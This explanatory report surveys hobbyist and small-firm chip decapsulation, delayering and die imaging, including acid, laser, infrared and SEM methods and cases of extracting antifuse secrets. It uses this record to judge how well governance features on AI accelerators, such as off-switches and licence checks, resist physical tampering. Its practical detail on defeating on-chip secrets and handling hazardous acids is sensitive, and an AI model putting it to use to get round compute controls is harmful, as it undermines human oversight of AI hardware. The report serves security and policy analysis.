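# Amateur chip opening and die imaging, and what it implies for governance features on AI accelerators

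## Who opens chips without a state behind them, and what their record can show

An integrated circuit, or chip, is an electronic circuit on a small piece of silicon (the die) inside a protective housing with electrical connections (the package). Removing enough of the package to expose the die is called decapsulation, or decapping, and the chip may or may not still work afterward. Chip companies open their own parts to find out why they failed. Hobbyists, video-game preservationists, independent researchers and small firms open chips made by others, and many publish the resulting photographs, circuit diagrams, programs and, occasionally, a key that the manufacturer meant to keep inside the chip.

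AI accelerators are the chips, mostly data-centre GPUs, that train and run AI models. Researchers and policy analysts have proposed building in functions that would report, prove or limit how and where people use these chips. Many of these governance features depend on a secret inside the chip, and the person they constrain has the chip in their possession. The public record of what amateurs and small firms have done to other chips is some of the best public evidence on how safe such a secret is.

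### Inside the package

The transistors lie at the bottom of the die, on the silicon. Layers of metal wiring above them, separated by insulation, join them into a circuit. A modern digital chip has anywhere from hundreds of thousands to billions of transistors, according to *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026). A photo of a freshly opened die, taken from above, mostly shows the top layer of metal. To see what lies beneath, someone has to remove the layers one at a time. This process, called delayering, destroys the die.

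How much a microscope can show depends on the chip's process node, the name for its manufacturing generation, such as 180 nm, 40 nm or 4 nm. Smaller numbers mean denser circuits, though they no longer match the size of any particular feature. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hardware Reverse Engineering* that modern circuits are too fine for visible light. The analyst then needs a scanning electron microscope (SEM) or a focused ion beam (FIB), an instrument that can image, cut and deposit material at nanometre scale.

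How hard a die is to photograph also depends on how it connects to its package. In older designs the die lies face up, and thin bond wires connect its pads to the package. In a flip-chip the die lies face down on balls of solder. John McMaster, an embedded-systems consultant with a chip lab in his garage, compared the two in an online question session that Maloney (2021) published as *Hack Chat Transcript, Part 1*. He said he could photograph a wire-bonded die without destroying much, but that a flip-chip required a much more invasive method. An opened chip can keep working for years if its owner treats it gently, but McMaster warned that removing a heat spreader sharply reduces the power a die can handle. That reduction is a much more serious problem for a data-centre GPU than for a game cartridge.

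An accelerator is also rarely a single die. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper, lists compute chiplets, memory chiplets and the interposer that connects them. It treats the connections between these parts as possible weak points, since an attacker might take the assembly apart and reassemble it differently without breaching a chip.

### Where a secret can sit

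A manufacturer can hide information in three places on a die, and they differ a great deal in how they look under a microscope.

Mask ROM is memory whose bits are part of the chip's physical pattern. Travis Goodspeed explains in *A Mask ROM Bit Extraction Tool* that putting the bits into one of the lithography masks, the stencils that produce the chip, is very expensive for each new program but very cheap for each chip. Nobody can change the contents afterwards. Every chip from that mask carries the same bits, so any secret stored in them is shared, and one successful reading exposes it for the whole model line.

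Programmable memory takes its contents after manufacture. EPROM and flash store bits as electrical charge, which an ordinary photograph does not show. Fuses store them as tiny links that a current has either broken or left whole, and a broken link is often visible. Writing a bit to an antifuse instead creates a connection, by rupturing a thin insulator. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, note that this insulator had already shrunk to about 1 nm more than twenty years ago, at or below what an SEM can resolve. Antifuses are cheap, need no extra manufacturing steps, and often hold keys. Small processors commonly keep the encrypted program in a separate flash chip that anyone can read and the decryption key in antifuses on the processor die, so the program's secrecy depends on a few hundred bits. Programmable memory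 can also give each chip its own key, called a per-device key, so that extracting one key exposes only the chip it came from.

The third place to hide a secret algorithm is the circuit itself. A designer can build the algorithm directly out of logic gates, leaving no stored program to steal. Recovering it requires reconstructing the netlist, the list of gates and the connections between them. Fyrbiak and colleagues hold that this always succeeds with enough resources, and that the main unknown is how much time and money it takes.

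### The people

Some people open chips just to look at them. Mikhail Svarichevsky, a software and optics engineer, began the photo archive Zeptobars in 2012 because he wanted to make integrated circuits at home and decided to study other people's first. By his own account in Zeptobars (2020), his first serious microscope cost $1,600, and he spent seven years replacing its parts before buying a used Olympus in 2019. Patrons helped pay for a camera. In 2020 he still wanted laser decapsulation, mechanical delayering and an SEM. Zeptobars (2025) was still posting dies one at a time, some from chips that readers had given him. Another photographer, under the name Fritzchens Fritz, had more than 450 die pictures online when Knight (2016), in *Check out these awesome homemade chip delidding images*, wrote about the collection. PC Gamer's *We can't buy an Nvidia RTX 3090* reported that by December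 2020 the same photographer had imaged the GPU die of an RTX 3090. Hobbyists can therefore photograph modern chips, but photographing a GPU die is far short of reading any bit stored in it.

Getting started with chip opening is easy. Ken Shirriff, who turns die photographs into circuit diagrams, advises beginners to buy the metal-can version of the 555 timer, a simple and very old chip, and open it with a hacksaw, according to Hackaday's *Ken Shirriff Chats About a Whole World of Chip Decapping*.

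Game preservationists open chips to recover the data inside. Some arcade boards contain protected chips whose program cannot be read through the pins, and an emulator, software that imitates the old machine, cannot run the game without that program. CAPS0ff volunteers open such chips and have transcribed contents one bit at a time, as described in Linux Journal's *Introducing the CAPS0ff Project*. Emulation General Wiki calls CAPS0ff probably the biggest group of its kind, and such groups often rely on donations for hardware.

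Independent security researchers overlap with both. Goodspeed built a home lab for photographing mask ROM and wrote the software that turns the pictures into bits, which he presented in *Recent Experiments with Mask ROMs* (2023). McMaster runs Siliconpr0n, a wiki where contributors document how to open chips, trace their circuits and get around their protection. It carries a warning that many of the procedures are extremely dangerous. He told the 2021 session that he picks targets by whether someone will help cover the costs and how the data will be used. By that test, he considers most modern chips fun to photograph but of little value, and better left to the photographers.

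Some firms open chips commercially. Texplained, in the south of France, was founded in 2013. Pell reported in *Hacking secure chips for the common good* that its co-founder, Olivier Thomas, had earlier assessed pay-television cards in a private laboratory of the broadcaster Canal+. Its chief executive, Clarisse Ginet, argued in RTM World's *Texplained Shields Chips from Attacks* that invasive attacks stopped being too technical and too costly some time ago, and cited her own small startup as proof. Texplained sells protection against such attacks, so she has a reason to overstate the threat. IOActive, the security consultancy that employs Zonenberg's team, has published its work in much more detail than Texplained has.

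University groups, notably in Bochum, Germany, do most of the published work on netlists. Karadağ and colleagues write that hardware reverse engineering lacks a broad hobbyist community, but they count only netlist recovery and analysis as part of the field, so their claim is compatible with the examples above of people photographing dies and reading memories. It is debatable whether academics have no state behind them, since the same survey lists government agencies and defence contractors among the field's main users and funders. This section includes academics who publish their methods and use instruments that a firm could also buy or rent, but excludes unpublished work by defence laboratories.

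### Home lab and hired lab

Equipment is a better guide than motive to what these people can do. A home lab is equipment that one person can own and run at home, such as microscopes, chemicals, polishing tools, a laser and perhaps an old SEM. That can be enough to read the mask ROM of sufficiently old chips, a job IOActive (2024) described as possible on a shoestring budget but very dependent on skill. A hired lab is a set of professional instruments that a small firm or an individual has bought second-hand, rents or uses by arrangement.

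One contest drew successful attacks from both individuals and a company. In 2024 Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, launched a microcontroller called the RP2350 and offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret from its antifuse memory. Four entries eventually won, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*. Aedan Cullen and Marius Muench both disturbed the chip's power supply, which did not require exposing the die. Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and fired a laser at the back of the die, using an apparatus he had built on a limited budget, which is home-lab work or very near it. IOActive read the antifuses with a focused ion beam (FIB). According to IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), this attack requires possession of the device, semiconductor deprocessing equipment, a FIB system and a matter of days.

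Hobbyist results have to stay separate from those of security firms in the rest of this report, because a result that needed a firm's ion beam is not evidence of what hobbyists can do. Some people fit both groups (McMaster had a garage lab, paying clients and hopes of a much better SEM), but the instruments used for a result usually determine which group it belongs in.

### The capability floor

The capability floor is the least that a designer must assume an attacker can do, based on what people without state backing have publicly done. Three rules for interpreting this lower bound are easy to get wrong.

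A published success shows only that people with that equipment can do what was actually done. Zonenberg and colleagues' method for reading antifuse memory needed about a day of sample preparation, a few hours on the FIB and, once they had practised on blanks, a single target chip. But the published method reads two neighbouring rows of memory together and recovers only whether at least one of the two bits is a 1. The team saw several possible ways to separate the rows but had not demonstrated them, so Raspberry Pi wrote that IOActive had "(almost)" shown the extraction. The minimum capability established by this work therefore includes the combined reading but not yet the separated one, though a designer would be unwise to rely on the difference.

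The lack of a known successful attack is weak evidence that a chip is secure. Before that work, vendors advertised antifuse contents as virtually impossible to detect by physical attack, academic literature agreed, and Zonenberg and colleagues knew of a well-known security-testing firm whose standing policy was to treat antifuse data as safe. All of them were relying on the absence of a break. Nobody claimed the contest prize by the first deadline either, but after Raspberry Pi doubled it and extended the contest to the end of the year, four valid entries came in. The work took longer than the month first allowed, and Muench described his as a multi-month project with many dead ends.

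Chips are often missing from the public record because nobody has seriously tried to analyse them. CAPS0ff (2018) opened a sample of one arcade game's chip, found much finer technology than the group had dealt with before, and set it aside for easier targets. Other work may exist but stay private because clients paid for it or lawyers would object. A gap in the record can therefore mean that the work is difficult, uninteresting or confidential, and outsiders can't tell which.

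A success on one chip does not automatically carry over to another, especially one from a newer process node. Raspberry Pi noted that IOActive had not yet tried its technique on other antifuse designs or nodes, though those involved believed it would apply broadly. AI accelerators are made on much newer nodes than most of the chips studied so far. In 2021, McMaster put his own limit for imaging and delayering at about 30 nm in theory and 60 nm in practice. Karadağ and colleagues could establish the node for 40 chip-level papers, most of which dealt with chips between 180 nm and 28 nm, generations that entered production between 1999 and 2010. Four papers covered the later FinFET transistors, at 22 nm and below, and none covered the gate-all-around transistors that manufacturers introduced around 2022.

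The published record alone cannot show whether that distance is a safety margin. Success against a 40 nm microcontroller does not show that a 4 nm accelerator could be broken the same way, but the lack of published work at 4 nm is only weak evidence that it could not. McMaster said he had no good process for delayering modern chips partly because he had not traditionally worked on them, and that his consulting was starting to change that. To get from the nodes where the record is solid to those used for accelerators, the argument has to rely on the physics and cost of each step.

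### The question for AI accelerators

Designers of governance features mostly assume a much stronger opponent than a hobbyist or a consultancy. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering many small licence-checking circuits across an accelerator, and its ambitious threat model is a nation state that has the chips and is openly trying to unlock them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers into tiers and assigns systematic decapping, microprobing and focused ion beam (FIB) circuit editing to nation states. These assumptions may be partly right. IOActive used its ion beam to image a circuit, which is easier than editing one, and no arcade enthusiast has run a campaign against thousands of chips. But people do decap chips in garages, and a consultancy can use an ion beam to enter a contest with a $20,000 prize.

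Planning for attacks by states is sensible if a treaty has to bind states, but it doesn't establish what a feature on an AI accelerator must withstand if no state ever attacks it. The attacker might be a smuggler with a container of restricted GPUs, or a data-centre operator who would rather not pay for a licence, with money to hire any laboratory willing to do the work. If the capability floor already covers what such an attacker needs, the feature fails against both them and states. If it doesn't, a state, or a hobbyist with a few free months, may still defeat the feature.

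## Opening the package with acid, laser and abrasion

In an ordinary chip package, the die is glued to a metal frame, and bond wires finer than a hair connect it to the frame's pins. The black "plastic" around them is epoxy resin with 80 or 90 per cent tiny glass spheres, according to Silicon Exposed's *Laser IC decapsulation experiments* (2013). The resin keeps out light, which would disturb the circuit. The glass is added because epoxy alone expands with heat at a very different rate from silicon. Anyone opening the package has to remove both materials without damaging what is underneath.

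How much of the chip has to survive depends on the purpose. A photograph needs only the die, so the wires can dissolve and the pins can fall off. The chip must still work, with its wires and pads intact, if an attacker wants to put needles on the running circuit, disturb it with a laser, or erase part of a memory with ultraviolet light and then read out the rest. *Chip Decapsulation* (Goodspeed, 2024) describes both kinds of opening, and keeping the chip working takes far more care.

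### Acid

Chip opening used to be exotic, but more and more people are now learning it, according to a Hackaday writer who opened chips for a large manufacturer in the 1980s (*Reverse Engineering Smart Meters, Now With More Fuming Nitric Acid*). Most of these people start with acid. Goodspeed's *Introduction to Reflux Decapsulation and Chip Photography*, written for the hacker journal PoC||GTFO, describes a beginner's method in which the whole chip goes into hot, concentrated nitric acid and the package crumbles off in chunks until the die comes free, usually without its wires. Hot sulphuric acid instead dissolves the package into fine black particles. The liquid turns opaque, which hides the progress, but fewer crumbs stay stuck to the die. Seven years after ZeptoBars (2012) described opening chips, the archive reported in an update that it had stopped using nitric acid for cleaning and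 instead repeated the sulphuric step when a die needed it.

Both acids break down the resin that holds the glass spheres together. The silicon survives because it grows a thin layer of oxide, which neither acid dissolves, and because the manufacturer covers the finished circuit with glass. Some older chips have bare top metal, which acid can reach. Hydrofluoric acid does dissolve glass, so people use it for delayering.

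Metal is the difficult part. Weak nitric acid unexpectedly corrodes it faster than strong acid does. In very strong acid, a protective layer of oxide forms on the metal, but water carries that layer away and exposes fresh metal. Goodspeed uses this effect to open chips and keep them working. He puts tiny amounts of fuming nitric acid, which contains almost no water, on the middle of the package. The acid eats a pit down to the die but leaves the wires and frame intact. He shows the result on a small microcontroller, the PIC16LC74.

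Beginners find acid opening hard to repeat. In *Method #26*, a hobbyist who posts as Quasi Scientist (2025) recorded repeated failures between November 2024 and the following summer. In nearly all of them, removing the package also removed the copper bond wires. The wires finally survived one attempt in May 2025, but the next two chips, left with acid on them for a few hours, had empty channels in the epoxy where the wires had been. The hobbyist guessed that the acid had weakened as it evaporated.

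Copper wires have caused problems for professionals too. Devaney (2016), in *Experiences with Decapsulation of Copper Bond Wire Devices using Laser Ablation*, told a NASA electronics meeting that his laboratory had seen only gold and aluminium wires until 2013, when it opened a part with acid and found the wires gone. The acid had also stripped copper from the surface of the die. Each exposure to acid thins a copper wire, and the finest wires survive only one. Devaney's rule was to cut one sample in cross-section to check its contents before decapping any others, which destroys a chip. Even then, settings that suited one part didn't always suit another from the same lot. He expected the next revision of the relevant US military standard to cover silver wires as well as copper. EAG's *Chemical Decapsulation Services (Decap)* treats gold and aluminium wires as standard and copper as more involved.

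Older packages can be harder to open than newer ones, though. McMaster and his colleagues chose a 1960s Fairchild logic chip for a public demonstration because its features were very large by modern standards. Fuming nitric acid, which opens modern epoxy fairly easily, failed on it until they took special measures, according to Hackaday's *Vintage Fairchild IC Proves Tough to Decap* (2019).

Opening packages with acid is dangerous. Goodspeed tells readers of his tutorial that they will probably get a little bit hurt. Overheated nitric acid gives off fumes that burn the lungs and rust any iron in the room. Nitric acid burns may go unnoticed until the skin itches or turns yellow, whereas sulphuric acid stings at once. Isopropyl alcohol, which is kept on the same bench for cleaning, detonates on contact with red fuming nitric acid. Quasi Scientist found that nitrile and latex gloves dissolved.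 Decapsulation, especially of epoxy, is one of the best-developed subjects on Siliconpr0n, so newcomers have plenty of instructions, but they still need a fume hood and some training.

Controls on buying these acids would slow people down but not stop them. Goodspeed describes an old technique that strips the package with boiling pine resin, the rosin used on violin bows, and cleans up with acetone. It is messy and only frees the die for photographs, but beauty and music shops sell all the materials.

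### Laser

In 2013, the blog Silicon Exposed tried opening four chips with a friend's carbon dioxide laser cutter instead of acid. In theory, the infrared beam should remove the package and spare everything else, because resin and glass absorb infrared light, most metals reflect it and silicon lets it through. In the test, the glass spheres in the package melted together instead of vaporising. On the one chip burned all the way down to the die, fused glass covered the surface and most of the bond wires had disappeared. The blogger eventually identified reddish patches around the hole as cranberry glass, coloured by gold from the vaporised wires.

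Professional laboratories avoid this problem by stopping the laser before it reaches the die. Devaney's team burns away the compound until the tops of the wires show, then removes the rest with a brief exposure to acid. If the laser cuts any deeper, the glass spheres can carry its light down to the die, where it melts the metal. Too much power also weakens or burns through the wires, and too little leaves mounds of residue. EAG sells the same combination of a laser-cut cavity and an acid finish. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *Using a Laser Cutter to Decap ICs* (2015) wrote that a chip opened entirely by laser no longer works.

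Some jobs don't require the laser to reach the die. After breaking three pins off a quadcopter's processor, a hobbyist called Carsten used a laser to burn the epoxy down to the metal frame and attached fine wire there. Hackaday's *CO2 Laser Decapping to Fix Soldering Mistake* (2015) praised the repair for its convenience.

Fibre lasers, which many metal engravers use, looked more promising. ZeptoBars eventually got a MOPA model, whose pulses the user can adjust. *Laser decapsulation* (2022) reports that tests on about 20 chips found no pulse energy that would remove the glass-filled plastic and leave the chip working. Some chips looked intact from a distance, with die and wires in place, but the circuit itself was gone. On others, a crust of glass spheres protected the die but also hid it.

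More recent accounts have mostly shown how little the equipment can cost:

- In 2024 Janne Taponen of the security firm Fraktal used a rig costing under $550, built for disturbing chips with laser light, to remove their packaging as well, according to *Fraktal's Open Source Laser Fault Injection Rig Has a Surprise Second Use*. A reader of Hackaday's *Laser Fault Injection Now With Optional Decapping* (2024) was surprised that a 2 W laser could do it in reasonable time.
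- In July 2025 Quasi Scientist exposed bond wires with a 1 W infrared laser that cost $200. The result was rougher than a fibre laser's, by the hobbyist's own account.
- A thesis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Decapsulation of Integrated Circuits Using Low Cost Laser Engravers*, describes turning a consumer engraver into a decapping machine with its own microscope camera. It opened chips successfully but left the problem of keeping them functional to further research.

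A stronger desktop engraver with a 20 W fibre laser starts at $2,999 on xTool's price list, but the listing doesn't show that it opens chips well. *Inside the Raycus RFL-P20QS 20W Q-switched 1064nm fiber laser* (2025) describes bare laser sources of that power as very inexpensive and warns that even a weak reflection of the beam is dangerous to the eyes.

So a cheap laser can expose the wires or the die. It is much less clear whether it can do so from the front, without acid, and leave the chip working. Fraktal's rig may be able to, since injecting faults into a dead chip would be pointless. But the 20 ruined chips at Zeptobars are more detailed evidence, and they suggest that it can't.

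### Saws, sandpaper and lids

Abrasion has a large advantage over the other methods because it can reach the die from below. The wires attach to the top of the die, and its underside rests on a metal plate. *Practical Methods for Decapping Chips*, from the security firm NetSPI, is written for amateurs who can't handle acids safely. It describes grinding through the bottom of the package and removing the plate, which leaves the wires untouched. NetSPI's staff used a belt sander to prepare several chips for a conference talk, and the chips still worked. They found that a chip may keep running even after someone accidentally grinds into the silicon.

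Grinding from the top leaves less room for error. One participant in McMaster's online session had thinned a plastic package until the die showed through the epoxy, but couldn't find a way to remove the last film without scratching the die. Clark, on the research blog of the security company WithSecure, suggests sandpaper only as preparation for acid and warns that too much sanding can damage the silicon. Others prepare the package with machine tools. Make:'s *How to Decap and Explore ICs* (2017) shows Ben Krasnow, who makes science videos, milling a pocket in the package before applying fuming nitric acid. Goodspeed saws the excess plastic off large packages to save acid and time.

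Heat and force are enough to open the package if the chip doesn't have to survive. NetSPI's simplest method is to heat the epoxy with a paint-stripping gun until it turns brittle, then break it away. This leaves some debris on the die and tears off its wires. In Hackaday's *Hack Chat Transcript, Part 2* (2021), McMaster said that heating and twisting can work well, but he tends to avoid it because it gives off fumes and breaks more chips. Another participant had tried it with an open flame but stopped after setting his hair on fire.

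Ceramic and metal packages are easier to open because the die sits in a cavity under a lid. For beginners without access to nitric acid, McMaster recommended ceramic packages, whose metal or glass-sealed lids shear off fairly easily and leave the die and wires in place. Removing the die can take more work, since some of these packages hold it on a gold-coated frame that ordinary acids don't dissolve. Goodspeed dissolves the gold with aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acids. Metal cans can be opened with a hacksaw. A Russian forum thread that began with someone sawing open a sealed metal box had grown to more than a hundred pages of opened parts by the time Hackaday's *Russian Decapping Madness* covered it. Removing a lid can also be hazardous. McMaster once opened a radiation-hardened chip and learned shortly afterwards that he had probably ground up a beryllium alloy, whose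 dust is toxic.

### Paying someone else

Amateurs can get a chip opened without learning these techniques. In 2016 the hardware company Dangerous Prototypes launched a mail-in service called Dirty Decapsulation, which Hackaday welcomed in *Dirt Cheap Dirty Decapping* (2016) as an alternative to finding an expert or handling fuming acid at home. The customer mails in a chip and receives a medium-quality picture of the die. The service's terms make it a poor choice for stealing secrets, because the picture can be used to check a chip's identity but doesn't show individual gates, the company keeps the chip, and it publishes the image unless the customer arranges otherwise. Hackaday put the price of anything better at a few thousand dollars.

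That is probably too high for opening alone. HKUST's SPADE Center, a university laboratory in Hong Kong, lists rates of HK$230 to HK$310 per device (roughly US$30 to US$40) for several common packages, apparently for manual decapsulation. CALCE, at the University of Maryland, uses acid to expose dies so that people can examine circuits while they run. McMaster also takes commissions. A customer who wants a working chip back will have to choose a service carefully, but opening the chip costs little compared with the rest of an attack.

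### Large processors, opened from the back

Big processors need a different approach because they are usually flip-chips, with the bare back of the silicon facing up. Many have a metal heat spreader glued or soldered over the silicon, and removing it, called delidding, is largely mechanical. Modern gaming GPUs have no heat spreader, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA Flagship Ampere Gaming GPU GA102 Gets Beautiful Die Shot* notes, so removing the cooler exposes the die.

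Amateurs' methods vary widely. A video maker called the Hackinator screwed an Intel Xeon server processor to a chopping block, heated it, prised off the heat spreader with a hunting knife and a screwdriver, and burned away the circuit board beneath with a blowtorch. The chip no longer worked by then, but after etching paste and a scrub with a toothbrush, a microscope showed intricate detail on the die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tech teardown specialist delids a Xeon with a blowtorch and hunting knife*. Fritzchens Fritz, who works more delicately, took infrared pictures of the RTX 3090 die, which measures 628 mm² and has 28.3 billion transistors on an 8 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *IR Photographer Shares Die Shots of Nvidia 3000 Series GA102 Silicon*.

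In January 2025 Tony Yu, the general manager of Asus China, supplied pictures of the newer die in the RTX 5090, which an analyst known as Kurnal annotated and shared, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GB202 "Blackwell" Die Exposed, Shows the Massive 24,576 CUDA Core Configuration* (2025). Nvidia has that chip made on a 4 nm process, the same generation as current data-centre parts of its family, and Yu took apart a flagship retail card to reach it, as TweakTown's *Check out these beautiful die shots of NVIDIA's new Blackwell GB202 GPU* describes. A good die picture usually takes many failed attempts, with cracked chips and burned skin, according to PC Gamer's *This spectacular GB202 die shot shows just how massive Nvidia's RTX 5090*. Yu runs part of a company that builds these cards, so his result is weaker evidence of what amateurs can do than Fritz's.

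The annotated picture shows where the caches, processor clusters and memory controllers sit. An infrared view through the back of a working chip gives about the same level of information. Silicon is transparent at these wavelengths, and Huang (2023) used this to check chips already soldered to a board for hidden circuitry without damaging them. His modified inspection camera cost about $180 and could confirm a chip's layout block by block but couldn't pick out individual gates, according to *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Lets You Peer at Chips' Inner Workings*. A later automated version, described in *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips*, images a whole chip in minutes at a resolution of about a micrometre. The features of a 4 nm chip are far smaller than that, so such an image won't reveal a key.

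Courdesses had to grind down to the back of the RP2350's die before he could fire a laser at it, but on a flip-chip that surface is already on top. The silicon weakens the beam, and the reader who commented on Fraktal's work for Hackaday thought hobby tools could thin a die enough to help, to under 50 micrometres, but that it would be slow and not easy.

Heat is probably the bigger nuisance. Removing the lid need not destroy the chip, since enthusiasts often run delidded processors with a cooler pressed directly onto the die. But the cooler then covers the surface an attacker wants to reach. Fritz ran a delidded Ryzen 5 7600, a 65 W desktop processor, without a cooler so that he could take thermal images. The system crashed after 60 seconds and one of the processor's dies cracked into five pieces, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ryzen 7000 I/O Die Cracks Into Five Tiny Chiplets During Experiment*.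 TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA H100 SXM Hopper GPU Pictured Up Close* (2022) lists Nvidia's H100 accelerator at 700 W. An attacker interested in one small security circuit might be able to leave the rest of the chip almost idle, which would make cooling much easier.

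## Photographing the die, and the public archives

Die photographers use a metallurgical microscope, which lights the surface from above. A school microscope lights a thin specimen from below, which doesn't work for a die because its metal wiring blocks visible light. At a magnification high enough to show the wiring, one picture covers only a small patch of the die. The photographer shifts the die slightly between pictures until they cover the whole surface, and software then joins them into a single image.

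### Tiles and stitching

Ken Shirriff's blog, which also hosts *Reverse engineering the ARM1, ancestor of the iPhone's processor*, has a guide to this process. His example is a Motorola 6820, the chip that connected the keyboard in the Apple I computer. The chip's metal lid popped off with a chisel. He recommends a microscope stage that moves the die precisely in two directions, and an overlap of at least 30 per cent between neighbouring pictures. Using too little overlap, as he did at first, can add hours of manual work later.

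Stitching software finds features that neighbouring pictures share and lines the pictures up on them. Chips are full of repeated blocks, which produce convincing but wrong matches. A few of these can spoil the whole image, since the software adjusts all the pictures together. Shirriff's first attempt came out as one crooked strip. Huang had the same problem with his infrared images. On his blog, Bunnie Studios, he explains that panorama software suits pictures of people and landscapes, and that it hides errors of a few pixels by blending the seams. Such errors are harmless in a holiday picture, but Huang wanted another program to count the gates in the finished image.

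The number of pictures needed grows quickly with magnification. The collector CPU Duke stitched 216 pictures into an image of the Intel 8008, an 8-bit processor from 1972, according to Tom's Hardware's *CPU collector stitches 216 micrographs to create high resolution die shot*. McMaster attempted a much larger image of an Intel i960, whose die measures 11.4 by 15.7 mm. On his blog, cmosfold (2012), he estimated that photographing the whole die through a 50× lens would take 32 hours. He stopped after about 24 because something had shifted halfway through and the later pictures were out of focus. By then he had about 6,200 pictures, enough for an image of 3.5 billion pixels. A motorised stage can photograph a grid like that unattended, but a loss of focus can then go unnoticed.

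### How fine a detail light can show

More magnification stops helping at some point, because light spreads slightly as it passes through a lens and every point on the die becomes a small blurred disc in the picture. The usual formula for the limit is

d = 0.61 λ / NA

where d is the smallest distance at which two points still look separate, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it collects. A lens working in air can't reach an NA of 1. A drop of oil between lens and die raises the practical maximum to about 1.4.

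With green light (550 nm) and a very good dry lens (NA 0.9), d is 0.61 × 550 / 0.9, or about 370 nm. Violet light (400 nm) and an oil lens (NA 1.4) reduce it to about 175 nm.

These figures are distances between the centres of two features, so they can't be compared directly with a process node. Wires 180 nm wide with 180 nm gaps between them have centres 360 nm apart, just under what green light can separate. Many features on real 180 nm chips are spaced more widely, but the estimate agrees with experience. ZeptoBars remarked in 2012 that the working memory (SRAM) of a 180 nm microcontroller from STMicroelectronics was at the limits of optical microscopy. A month later, the archive stripped the metal from a Russian radiation-hardened chip, also made at 180 nm, and found little to see underneath.

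Violet light and oil would in theory separate wires half as wide, but the wires on today's chips are far narrower still. Jeff Geerling's *Die shots and transistor-level debugging on Raspberry Pi 5* shows the computer's two main chips, made at 40 nm and 16 nm, and notes that the transistors on both are much too small for an ordinary optical microscope. Larger structures are still visible on these dies, including memory arrays, processor cores, the coils of analogue circuits and a tiny raspberry in one corner.

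### Removing layers and photographing again

A photograph of an untouched die may not show even the top metal, because many manufacturers coat the finished chip with polyimide, a tough yellowish plastic. xDevs' *Silicon art for the end of year 2025* (2025) reports that the hobbyist Ilya Tsemenko could see very little of an old Toshiba memory chip through this coating. He used 800-grit sandpaper to get through the protective layers of a Pentium III.

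McMaster examined the Raspberry Pi 5's processor more carefully, after Geerling gave him several of the computers and some money. He photographed the polyimide, polished it off and photographed the metal, then etched away the wiring with chemicals and photographed the bare silicon. Only the last set clearly showed the four processor cores. A small grid of marks on the die suggested to Geerling that the chip had 11 layers above the silicon, so most of the wiring does not appear in any of the three sets.

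Which layers someone needs to see depends on what they are looking for. In March 2026 a researcher posting as infosecdj (2026) polished a die down to its second metal layer. Scraps of the third layer still covered part of the logic, but the second had started to peel at the edges, so the researcher took the picture then instead of risking more polishing. The picture was good enough to identify three SRAM arrays and what looked like a block of ROM. A closer view of the circuits around the connection pads, with only the lowest metal layer left, showed that this layer carried power and the short connections inside each gate. The wiring between gates was in the layers above.

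Finding a memory therefore takes one good picture near the bottom of the stack, but recovering a circuit takes a complete set of aligned pictures for every wiring layer. If a layer comes off badly, the work has to start again on another chip. Published designs make the result easier to check. ZeptoBars (2024) removed the metal from a chip made through TinyTapeout, a project in which many people share one small production run, and posted the photographs with the original design files. The chip was made on a 130 nm process, and the archive's owner had designed part of it.

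### Infrared from behind

Infrared pictures like Fritz's of the RTX 3090 show a flip-chip's circuits through the back of the die. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, explains why an ordinary camera can take them. Silicon turns from opaque to transparent between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm. Camera sensors are also made of silicon, so they gradually lose sensitivity over the same range. At 1,000 nm a sensor keeps about a tenth of its best sensitivity, and a die 0.3 mm thick passes about a tenth of the light. The resulting signal is roughly a hundredth of the usual strength, which a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds can make up for.

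The light reflects off the lowest metal layer, which takes the most work to reach from the front. For his demonstration, Huang removed the filter that blocks infrared from reaching the camera's sensor and lit the die with two LEDs. He drew on an earlier university project that used a commercial laser microscope costing about a million dollars, and on similar work by Fritzchens Fritz, who used an ordinary Sony camera.

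The drawback is low resolution. Even with the NA 0.9 lens from the calculation above, light of 1,070 nm can't separate features closer together than about 725 nm. Huang's sharpest pictures had pixels 1.13 micrometres wide. He puts the height of a typical logic gate in a 28 nm process at 0.8 micrometres, so a whole gate would fit inside one pixel. On a 55 nm chip, he could make out the large transistors that drive the pads and the amplifiers along the edge of each memory.

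Huang went further with a 22 nm chip, the Baochip-1x, in Bunnie Studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026). He wanted to know whether a buyer could check that a chip contains no hidden memory. The Baochip-1x has partly public source code and packaging meant to allow infrared inspection. A group called Fail Sec Labs photographed it with an expensive laser microscope. Each column of memory needs its own amplifier, shared between four bits, and these amplifiers are wide enough to count. The individual memory cells and the rows are too small to count, so Huang worked out the number of rows from the source code.

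An extra block of memory would stand out at once, even on the home-built version of his equipment. He thought the odds of spotting a single extra row, added by someone with privileged access to the factory, were about even, and somewhat better at 22 nm. One row is enough to hold a cryptographic key. So an inspector with the source code, a chip that is easy to inspect and professional pictures could still miss key-sized storage. An attacker studying a 4 nm accelerator would have none of those advantages.

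### What an electron microscope adds

A scanning electron microscope uses electrons instead of light, so the limit calculated above does not apply. Huang writes that it can show even the latest nanometre-scale transistors. But it images only the surface, so the chip has to be delayered first. His example is a picture by Felix Domke, who had etched away the upper metal with hydrofluoric acid to show individual transistors.

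A second-hand SEM would therefore take a home lab well past the 180 nm barrier, but it would not make delayering easier and might make it harder, because it would show polishing faults that a light microscope blurs. Professionals struggle with preparation too. When engineers at Kleindiek Nanotechnik, a German maker of instruments for electron microscopes, prepared a Raspberry Pi 5 processor for Geerling, its layers separated. They still placed three needles on a single 16 nm transistor and confirmed by measurement that it worked.

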